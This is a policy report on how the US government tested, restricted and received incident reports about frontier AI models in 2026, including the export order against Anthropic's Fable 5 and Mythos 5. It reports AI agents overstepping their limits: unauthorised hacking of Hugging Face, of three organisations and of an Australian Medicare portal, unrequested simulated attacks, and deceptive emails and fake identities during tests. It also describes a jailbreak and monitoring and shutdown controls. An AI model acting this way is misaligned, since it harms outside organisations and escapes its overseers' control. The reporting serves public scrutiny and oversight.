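Members of Congress objected too. Representative Lori Trahan argued that a civilian agency should oversee AI, rather than the national security apparatus, so that people could see and question the oversight. Other lawmakers attacked the administration's "ad-hoc" AI strategy, according to Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, feared instead that the administration was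 secretly building a licensing regime.

According to the order's preamble, the administration prefers a voluntary process because it wants to avoid stifling innovation with burdensome regulation. Forlini could not establish whether the administration kept the framework private for national security, to avoid outside input or for some other reason. There is a good case for keeping the benchmark itself secret, since a developer who had seen the questions could train a model to do badly on them. But officials could protect the questions and still publish which models are eligible, who reviews them and what may happen after a bad result.

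### Reporting what goes wrong during testing

Like CAISSI, the UK's AI Security Institute tests models with their developers' cooperation and cannot block a release, but it has published detailed results, such as those for the 32-step network attack. Testing a dangerous model can itself cause an incident, and the institute has been open about its own mishaps. Nolan reports that during the institute's cybersecurity tests in July 2026, two models took 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The actions included creating fake identities on the software platform GitHub and sending deceptive emails. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off key safeguards. It said the 19 actions came from a few connected behaviours and were not 19 separate incidents.

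On 16 October 2026, the American agencies NIST, NSA and CISA issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable AI agents. Most concern technical controls, such as limiting what an agent can access, monitoring it and being able to shut it down quickly. The rest cover preparing staff and telling others about incidents.

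Under the guidance, an "SI control incident" requires significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's rules or security measures, though the operator need not have spelled those rules out. Nobody outside the company has to be harmed, which makes the definition much wider than the incident definitions in the state laws. It also covers more than hacking, so an agent could cause a control incident by making an unauthorised payment or moving machinery without permission.

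Some alarming cases don't count as "uninstructed." If an outsider hides text on a web page that tricks an agent into attacking a company, the agent counts as instructed under the guidance, because an adversary directed it. The same applies if someone has secretly trained a model to misbehave on cue. Both would normally be cybersecurity incidents, and other reporting rules may apply to them.

An event only has to carry a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident to count as a near-miss. Suppose engineers found they had left an internet connection open in a test environment, and an agent known to look for such openings had run there for a week without using it. That would plausibly be a near-miss, and reporting it could alert other developers to a weakness they share. However, the guidance leaves incident severity scores to future work, so two companies could disagree about whether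 an action was "significant" enough to report.

Voluntary reports of either kind go to CAISSI and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center, after any legally required reports. According to the National Law Review, these voluntary reports should focus on what the agent did without permission and why, not only on which systems it compromised. This is useful because a conventional breach report might record that an attacker entered through a stolen password without mentioning that the attacker was the company's own model.

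The practices are voluntary but may gain some legal force. The National Law Review expects them to become a benchmark for judging whether a company designed and used AI reasonably. If they do, a developer that ignored them could have to explain this in court. NIST also plans to update its main incident-response guidance and study what AI incident reports need to contain, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

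### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

In autumn 2026 the White House turned to developers' internal safeguards. On 29 September, President Trump and executives from Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pledge that Trump has called "morally binding". The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of its wording. Each company promised to:

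- monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended), especially around cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats;
- give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work;
- have an independent outside auditor or evaluator check them as well;
- set up an independent committee of its board to receive the resulting reports and make sure that the company fixes any problems.

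These reports go to the company's own board, and none of the four promises involves telling the government about a dangerous capability. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord also lacks a government-appointed auditor and a single testing method. Auditors at two companies could therefore apply quite different standards. Still, an outside auditor might notice a result that managers had played down, and the board would then find it harder to claim it had not known.

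Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Scott Kupor of the Office of Personnel Management and Emil Michael, a Pentagon undersecretary. They report to Trump and his chief of staff. As of early October, nothing the government had released gave the task force a role in enforcing the accord, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*.

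The task force could matter more for reporting. Its charter calls for a review of how the government learns about breaches, hacks and other AI incidents, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. The task force must then recommend ways to strengthen the federal response using agencies' existing powers. Clayton said it would have 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the government should do about them. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, counts the 120 days from the first official meeting on 15 October, which would put the deadline in mid-February 2027.

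Michael, a Pentagon official, is also building a system for developers to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (ways of getting around a model's safeguards) and other issues. It could carry reports from the whole industry. Most of the listed issues are incidents, and it is unclear whether a company would be expected to report a dangerous but well-guarded model.

The task force's leaders have warned companies that "delayed notification" will "not be tolerated". But no general federal deadline for reporting AI incidents is in force, so developers can't easily tell when a notification is late. Participants did not discuss new laws or rules at the first meeting, according to a White House account that Stan cites.

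On 3 December, members of the task force met the six companies to set dates for carrying out the accord. According to the White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company is to form its internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. The companies are also to announce a process for controls that keep models from accessing systems in unexpected ways. The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) adds that they must draft roadmaps for cybersecurity and biosecurity by the same date.

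The companies are to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They "will aim to" have their board committees meet by then to review compliance, which is weaker than a promise to do so. These dates make the accord easier to check, since outsiders can ask in January whether a company has hired an auditor. But the White House statement, as CNA quotes it, mentions no penalty for missing a date or duty to show the government an auditor's findings.

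### What happens if a test finds a model too dangerous?

The published documents do not set out a procedure for stopping the release of a model that government testers consider too dangerous. They provide for milder responses, and most of these depend on the developer:

| Arrangement | What can follow a worrying result | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department agreements, as NIST describes them | "Voluntary product improvements" | The developer |
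| Executive Order 14409 | Government access for up to 30 days, then release to trusted partners | The developer decides whether to take part and when to release; both sides choose the partners |
| August framework | Unpublished; press reports describe the review but not what follows it | Unknown |
| October incident practices | Shut down the agent, investigate, and restart when senior leaders accept the risk | The developer's leaders |
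| White House Accord | The company fixes the problem and a board committee oversees this | The company |

The unpublished testing agreements could include a promise to delay release if evaluators raise a serious objection, and the unpublished August framework could explain how officials would take a disagreement to the President. If so, only the parties know these terms, and a developer that did not attend the August meeting could not plan for them.

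In practice, a developer might well agree to wait to protect its reputation, and officials could remind it that agencies have other powers, as Anthropic discovered in June. But before submitting a model, a company cannot tell from the published documents whether a bad result would lead to a private conversation about safeguards or to an export restriction. A cautious company might accept that risk, but one that has less money or a competitor about to launch has a reason not to submit its model. The Congressional Research Service warns that the voluntary design could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part.

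Suppose the company in the opening case does everything the government asks. CAISSI confirms that the model can take over the simulated network, the Director of the NSA designates it a covered frontier model, and officials spend 30 days using it to find and fix flaws. They conclude that defenders need six more months. Under the published terms of the order, the company could still give the model to its trusted partners on day 31 and then release it to the public whenever it liked. Officials would have to persuade the company to wait or find legal authority elsewhere to block the release.

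## What did developers tell the government in 2026?

In 2026, developers told US officials about dangerous models before releasing them, in one case about a month ahead. They seem to have been slower to admit that their models had broken into other people's computers. OpenAI knew for at least four weeks that one of its agents had breached an Australian government website before it told the government.

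### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic opened an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to wide internal use on 24 February, according to the system card, its technical report on the model. It had first completed a 24-hour review of whether the model might damage the company's own systems. In testing, the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Outside groups, including government organisations, also tested it for cyber, weapons and loss-of-control risks.

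On 29 March, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Anthropic was privately warning senior officials that its unreleased model made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely that year. A draft blog post about the model had already leaked. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April in *Project Glasswing* (2026), and gave access to 11 launch partners and more than 40 other organisations so that they could find and fix flaws in important software. The company told Platformer, for *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, that it had briefed CISA and CAISI, among others, before the launch. It had also offered to help the government evaluate the model, but Platformer could not tell whether officials were accepting the offer.

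According to a footnote in the system card, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the company to withhold the model from the public. Anthropic chose to withhold it, and a competitor with the same test results might have released it.

On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell met the heads of large banks at the Treasury to warn them about Mythos and similar models, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Bloomberg relied on unnamed sources, but White House adviser Kevin Hassett confirmed the meeting on television, according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026).

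The NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos by mid-April, two sources told Axios for *Scoop: NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). The sources did not make clear how the NSA was using it, but other organisations mostly used it to look for weaknesses in their own systems. Anthropic had briefed CISA on the model, but the agency did not yet have access, according to Axios' *Scoop: CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). CISA could learn of the danger from a briefing, but its staff needed the model to find out which systems were exposed. The agency had lost more than a third of its workforce, though it is unclear whether this caused the delay. In June, Defense One (2026) reported that CISA was still trying to start using the model, and that federal technology leaders had complained that the White House's cyber office had not properly briefed them on how to use it.

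The White House also opposed Anthropic's plan to give roughly 70 more organisations access to the model, citing security and a shortage of computing power, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Dean Ball, who co-wrote the administration's AI Action Plan, said in The Hill's *Anthropic’s Mythos puts DC, Wall Street on high alert* (2026) that "the administration was not prepared to deal with this."

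### GPT-5.6

OpenAI began a limited release of GPT-5.6 on 26 June, after showing the model to the government for about a month. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the model at the White House in early June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The White House offices responsible for cybersecurity and for science and technology then asked OpenAI to start with a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. The request was voluntary, but OpenAI had good reason to agree because the Commerce Department had ordered restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 about two weeks earlier.

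About 20 companies took part in the preview. Axios reported that the government had approved them, while OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) said only that the company had told the government about their participation. These arrangements differ because approval would have let officials reject a customer. After further tests by CAISI, the administration cleared a wide release, and OpenAI launched the model publicly on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) describes this as a case-by-case negotiation.

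OpenAI and the government apparently judged the danger by different standards. OpenAI said GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version, did not reach the Critical cyber level in its Preparedness Framework. In tests on two web browsers, the model found bugs and some components of an attack but did not produce a complete working attack on its own. A source told Axios that officials stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. Officials also wanted to give intelligence agencies time to identify threats before hostile governments and criminals could use the model, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026), citing The Information.

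OpenAI accepted the limits as the quickest way to a broad release, but argued against making them the long-term default because they kept useful tools from defenders as well as attackers. The objection is reasonable when the government has published no standard that a company can meet. It is a weaker argument against any delay, because defenders need a head start on attackers.

### GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, its next major model. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, after several days of internal tests. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI slowed the model's development and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements.

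On 1 September, 25 days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating. OpenAI began a limited rollout two days later.

It is unclear whether OpenAI warned US officials privately before 7 August, or whether Astra went through the review framework that the White House had discussed with companies three days earlier. The UK's AI Security Institute did test a pre-release version. In 29.2% of runs with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, the model carried out an unrequested simulated attack on targets outside its assignment, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web reported these results in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) on 28 September, more than three weeks after the rollout began. OpenAI's Critical rating describes what a model is able to do, so officials could not have learned from it how often Astra would attack without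 being asked.

### The break-ins by OpenAI and Anthropic models

Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI discovered only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to the company's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). It therefore did not know it had an incident to report until four days after Hugging Face had told the public. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, later found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

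Fortune (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models involved in the attack. It had gone on general sale two days before the attack began, after the government's extra testing. The other was an unreleased model that OpenAI has since deactivated. The agents were running in an internal evaluation, not as a customer would use them, so the attack does not prove that CAISI's tests were poor. But a government test of a single model before release could easily miss what hundreds of copies would do together.

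OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the incident and the early evidence about Astra had made its work on monitoring and containing models during training more urgent.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. The evaluations dated back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), and malicious software from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth hacking incident in September.

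Anthropic may already have had a duty to tell US officials about the breaches. Rinehart records that when the Commerce Department lifted its restrictions on 30 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to inform the government of "any malicious activity". This might cover only misuse by customers, or also attacks by Anthropic's own models. It is not clear when Anthropic discovered the breaches or whether it told any government before 30 July.

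### The Australian Medicare portal

Much more is known about the breach in Australia, because the government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in November after a senator's request. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending early on 19 June (still 18 June in the United States) when it got past restrictions on the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website with aggregate data from the national health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public files. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records.

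Some press reports, including KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026), give the date as 18 July, but the released documents support June.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of past agent runs. The company did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, when it emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, uses for security tips from the public. Staff checked that inbox once a day and noticed the message almost 36 hours after it arrived.

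Services Australia treated the email much like any other report of a software flaw. Its staff confirmed the flaw on 15 September, rated the impact "low", informed the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's signals intelligence agency, and took the portal offline. The Prime Minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute heard only on 19 September. The low rating was defensible given that the stolen files were not very sensitive, but it did little to reflect that an AI agent had broken into a government system without anyone asking it to.

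Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September, Australian time. He said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to inform the government and had done so in an unacceptable way. Altman acknowledged to him that the company's protocols "were not up to scratch here", according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible for Services Australia, conceded that the agency could have managed the inbox better.

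The size of its review helps explain why OpenAI took so long to find the breach, but not why it waited another four weeks to send an email. OpenAI's disclosure framework, published on 16 September, puts cases that affect outsiders on a "Slow Track" for security reasons. Delaying publication makes sense while a flaw remains open, because attackers could use the details. But the website's owner needs to be told at once so they can fix the flaw.

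The head of cybersecurity at Services Australia planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach without mutual agreement. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the Australian government's inquiry is examining both OpenAI's failures and the government's, including why government systems did not detect the intrusion. The inquiry will also consider whether OpenAI could face criminal charges.

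### How long did the warnings take?

| Case | Event or finding | Developer knew | Government told | Public told | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (capability) | During testing; wide internal use began on 24 February | Exact date not established | By 29 March | 7 April, after a leak in March | Up to 33 days from wide internal use to notice; notice at least 9 days before the announcement |
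| GPT-5.6 (capability) | Not established | Not established | Around late May | 26 June; press reports on 25 June | Notice about a month before the limited release |
| GPT-6 Astra (capability) | Tests in early August | 6 August | By 7 August, through the public statement | 7 August | 1 day at most from conclusion to notice |
| Hugging Face (incident) | 11–13 July | 20 July | Not established | 16 July, by Hugging Face | 7 to 9 days from event to discovery |
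| Medicare portal (incident) | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September | 83 days from event to notice, including at least 29 after discovery; 97 days to public disclosure |
| Three organisations breached by Anthropic models (incident) | From April | Not established | Not established | 30 July | Three to four months from the earliest evaluations to public disclosure |

The Medicare dates in the table are Australian. The widely quoted figure of 84 days is the time from the American date of the breach to the Australian date of the email.

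Warnings before release reached the government faster than the one admission after harm whose date is known, partly because developers choose when to test a model's capabilities and look at the results, whereas a break-in can go unnoticed among billions of agent runs. In the Medicare case, up to 54 of the 83 days passed before OpenAI recorded the breach. Better monitoring might have shortened that period, but a legal deadline that starts at discovery would not have. Such a deadline could have shortened the other 29 days, but the incident rules in California, New York and Illinois would probably not have applied, since nobody was injured and the damage was small.

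Developers also have more to gain from announcing a capability than from admitting a breach. An early briefing can win officials' support for a launch, and a warning that a model is unusually powerful also publicizes it. Platformer notes that critics have often accused AI companies of using such warnings as marketing. A breach can lead to lawsuits and criminal inquiries, so the companies' promptness with Mythos Preview and Astra is weak evidence of how quickly they would report one.

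Six cases are too few to measure how developers usually behave, and the companies supplied most of the facts. The table omits breaches that no one discovered or admitted. It also omits any classified briefings, so the NSA or the Pentagon could have known about a model well before the dates given.

### Who acted on them?

The US capability warnings went mainly to civilian officials at the White House, the Treasury, the Commerce Department and CISA. The NSA is publicly known to have used Mythos Preview, and Tech Brew lists the Pentagon as a participant in Project Glasswing, but neither is publicly known to have restricted any of the models in the table. Project Glasswing's participants initially worked under confidentiality terms, which Anthropic later relaxed so that they could share findings with other companies' security teams, regulators and the public. The change probably helped defenders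 more than a general warning could, because a company must know where a flaw is to fix it.

OpenAI emailed a civilian agency in Australia about the breach, and five days passed before that agency told the ASD. The ASD contacted OpenAI the next day, helped arrange a technical briefing and supported the forensic investigation. Emailing the ASD directly would probably have saved most of those five days.

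Members of Congress have criticised both the companies and the administration. In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). In August, the lawmakers Tucker described had complained about the administration's improvised approach to AI.

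## What happened when the government ordered a model offline?

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone that night. The department withdrew the order 18 days later. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the order as the first known US use of export controls to regulate a particular frontier model on national security grounds.

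### Distrust before the release

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic released both on Tuesday 9 June, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 went to the general public with strong protections against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer protections and went only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive work.

Some officials already distrusted Anthropic over who could use Mythos. In *How Anthropic lost the White House’s trust*, a Washington Post report reprinted by The Spokesman-Review, two unnamed White House officials said Anthropic had given the administration a list of 111 organisations due to receive Mythos, and officials approved it. They said the company later disclosed that about 50 more already had access, and took days to name them. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials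 suspected of having ties to China. A person close to Anthropic said the company quickly cut off that customer and had not withheld its name.

The White House said officials threatened export controls at that point, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), but the person close to Anthropic told the Post that the first threat came on 12 June.

Anthropic told the government about the Fable 5 launch in advance. Officials did not object, according to a source close to the company cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Two days later, Anthropic was making the stronger claim that it had "explicit approval".

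### How the warning reached the government

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested Fable 5 and found a jailbreak that got around its safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) gives the fullest account of what happened next, based on conversations with more than half a dozen people on various sides.

Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a scheduled call about something else. They encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the response to Mythos because of the threat to banks. Jassy spoke to Bessent that day and added that the cyber capabilities of other companies' models worried him too.

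This version comes from two sources familiar with Amazon, who may want the warning to look accidental. Axios reported that Amazon called officials on Thursday night specifically to share its findings, and that at least five other companies contacted senior officials that evening and the next morning. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown*, also described Jassy as one of several technology leaders who raised concerns. Amazon has said only that governments often ask for its advice on security risks and that it keeps those discussions private.

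The link between Amazon's report and the order is well supported, since Anthropic also says the order came after the government learned of the report. It is unclear whether Jassy expected officials to react so strongly, or what the other companies told them.

In these accounts, the warning went to the Treasury Secretary without first going to CAISI, whose staff could have tried to reproduce the result and compared it with what other models do. The government acted about a day after the warning.

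### The order of 12 June

An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said the company got a call at 1 pm, Washington time, giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. Herrera and Nolan report that officials gave Anthropic a choice between fixing the jailbreak and removing the models.

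The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 pm, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). By about 10 pm both models were offline.

In *Emergency Pod* (Schneider, 2026), Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official, identified the document as an "is-informed letter". The government uses such a letter to tell one company that a named item now needs an export licence. Reuters, which saw a copy, reported in The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* that Anthropic would need a licence to export the models to any country or provide them to any foreign national, wherever that person was. Breaking the rule would bring "prompt criminal and civil penalties".

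Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the reason was the risk of diversion, meaning that the models could end up with users who should not have them. He named military intelligence users in China, Russia and other countries of concern.

His reason doesn't fully match the event that prompted the letter. A jailbreak is as useful to an American criminal as to a foreign spy, but the letter put no restriction on Americans. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that officials also suspected a China-linked group of having used Mythos. That suspicion would fit an export order better, but an Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had not raised Chinese access when discussing the jailbreak and the controls.

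### Why Anthropic switched the models off for everyone

Export controls usually apply to things that cross a border, but US rules also cover "deemed exports", in which someone gives controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States. An American company that shows a controlled design to a Canadian engineer in its California office may need a licence, just as if it had sent the design to Canada.

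An engineering company can comply with this rule because it can check its engineers' papers. Anthropic said it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people, and it had no reliable way to verify their nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because a user in the United States may be a foreign national. Export rules generally treat permanent residents like citizens, so an accurate check would have to cover immigration status as well as nationality.

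The problem is harder with business customers, many of which connect a model to their own software through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. Greenberg Traurig warns that a foreign employee could use a restricted model through a coding tool or a sales platform. Anthropic might know which company sent a request but not which employee made it, so each customer would have to check its own staff.

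The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California's Institute for Global Conflict and Cooperation called the order "not well thought-out", because it stopped even Canadian and British staff from doing research and development. According to McGuire, the Biden administration had generally exempted most of its controls on emerging technology from the deemed-export rule because of the rule's effect on American business.

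Switching the models off for everyone was the only safe way for Anthropic to comply that evening, because the order took effect immediately and a service limited to verified Americans would have taken time to build. Some experts doubted that export rules cover remote use of a model at all, but testing that view overnight would have risked criminal penalties.

### Was the order justified?

Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The company argued that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially halt new releases. It did not object to the government having the power to block unsafe models, but it wanted Congress to set out a transparent and fair process based on technical facts.

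Anthropic later tested whether other models could reproduce the findings in Amazon's report. Many less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same software flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including its small Haiku 4.5.

Anthropic had a stake in this result. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, also thought the government's response was far out of line with the report, though she had received the report from Anthropic. On 14 June, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company.

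The administration objected partly to Anthropic's attitude. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had dismissed the jailbreak as not serious and refused to fix it. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused. Another official complained to Axios that Anthropic had known a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway. Anthropic had publicly acknowledged that risk at launch, and it suspects that no developer can currently prevent every jailbreak.

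The officials' better argument was about the power of the model behind the safeguards. One told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not pass the bar that Mythos had set. On this view, a small hole in Fable 5's safeguards matters more than the same hole in a weaker model's, because someone might widen it and reach much more dangerous abilities. Anthropic replied that it deliberately blocks many probably harmless requests as a safety margin, and that the jailbreak had unlocked only requests within that margin. This explanation is plausible, but officials could not have confirmed it in an afternoon.

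Some critics saw the order as part of a campaign against Anthropic, which was already fighting the Pentagon over limits on military use of its models. Cody (2026) describes the order as one half of a "double-pronged attack" in *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold*. McGuire cited deep personal animosity between the government and the company and wondered whether OpenAI or Google would ever have been treated this way. Sacks denied that the order was connected to the Pentagon dispute.

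There is some evidence for both readings. An administration official told Axios, "They screwed us", which does not sound like a purely technical judgement. But two weeks later the White House also asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6, so officials were evidently worried about other companies' powerful models too. That was only a request, whereas Anthropic received an order backed by criminal penalties. Bad relations may therefore better explain how harshly the government acted than why it acted at all.

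### From shutdown to settlement

Senior Anthropic technical staff had reached Washington by Sunday 14 June. On Monday they met officials at the Commerce Department, including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. Herrera and Nolan report that the talks had ended by Tuesday with the controls still in place. Officials were reportedly insisting on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many experts consider impossible.

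On 18 June, Politico reported that the two sides were working on a joint method for judging when a jailbreak was seriously dangerous. This made a resolution possible, because Anthropic could meet a standard based on severity but could not promise to prevent every jailbreak.

The department lifted the controls in two stages. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. This covered a list of named organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). Fable 5 remained restricted (Constantin, 2026, *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders*). The government thus released the version with weaker safeguards first. This makes sense if the main worry was diversion, because officials knew who would be using Mythos 5 but could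 not know who would be using Fable 5.

Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. His letter, which Reuters saw and Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, summarised, said that Anthropic had agreed to:

- proactively detect and address security risks;
- cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models;
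- report any malicious activity to the government.

The department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke these commitments.

Anthropic described its side of the settlement in more detail. Before it broadly releases a model that significantly advances capabilities relevant to national security, it will give government partners expanded access so that they can test the model and its safeguards. It will notify officials of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and show them its threat reports before publication. It also promised staff and computing power for joint research, and help in developing a voluntary industry standard.

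The two accounts differ on reporting. Lutnick's letter refers to "any" malicious activity, while Anthropic's statement refers to "significant" jailbreaks and misuse patterns. Because millions of people use the company's models, officials could receive a few reports or a great many, depending on which wording applies. Neither account gives a deadline for reports or says that Anthropic must delay a release if government testers object.

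Anthropic also added a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks dangerous ones. The company says the classifier stops the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases, but also blocks harmless coding work more often. Anthropic also says that government researchers at CAISI tested both the new safeguards and the ones in place when the department issued its order, and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. It was not immediately clear which change or promise had persuaded officials to lift the order, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

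### How well did the order contain the model?

| | 12–26 June | 26–30 June | From 1 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 for the public | Off worldwide | Off worldwide | On, with the new classifier |
| Mythos 5 for listed US organisations | Off | Allowed | On |
| Mythos 5 for other partners, including foreign ones | Off | Off | No licence needed; Anthropic coordinates wider access with officials |
| Anthropic's foreign employees | Barred from both models | Allowed to use Mythos 5 | Allowed to use both |
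| Model weights | Stayed with Anthropic | Stayed with Anthropic | Stayed with Anthropic |
| Anthropic's other models and competitors' models | On | On | On |

The order took effect quickly, with users losing access about nine hours after the 1 pm call and less than five hours after the letter. But Fable 5 had already been public for three days, and anyone who had used it to find a software flaw still knew about the flaw.

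The order stopped people from using the jailbreak only because Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality and so shut the models off for everyone. If it had been able to check, it could have complied with the letter and still left Fable 5 running for Americans with the jailbreak unfixed.

Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the letter required Anthropic to delete the weights, hand them over or stop research. Anthropic's American employees could lawfully keep working with both models and use them to help build a successor. The order therefore restricted access to the models but did not reduce their capabilities. It would not have stopped anyone from using a stolen copy or a downloaded open-weight model.

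Cody argues that the restriction was hard to sustain while comparable capabilities remained available elsewhere. Anthropic's tests support this for the specific results in Amazon's report, but not for Mythos 5 as a whole, which Anthropic says finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model. Keeping that ability from hostile governments for 18 days could have had some value, although there is no public evidence that any of them was about to use it.

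The order also cut off people who were using Mythos 5 for defence. Listed US organisations lost access for two weeks, and foreign partners for longer. Customers who had built Fable 5 into their products had to switch to another model without warning.

The wider harms are harder to measure. A Deutsche Bank strategist warned that lasting restrictions would be bad news for US technology companies, according to Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026). Some European lawmakers called Washington's power to cut off access a "kill switch" and said the EU needed its own AI. McGuire feared that investment would suffer if developers came to expect a drastic response to any flaw in a powerful model. That expectation could also discourage companies from reporting dangerous results.

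Anthropic still had the weights, so restoring Fable 5 was technically easy and took less than a day once the company had permission. Anthropic and the government spent the other 18 days negotiating, partly because they had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was.

### What the Pentagon and the NSA did

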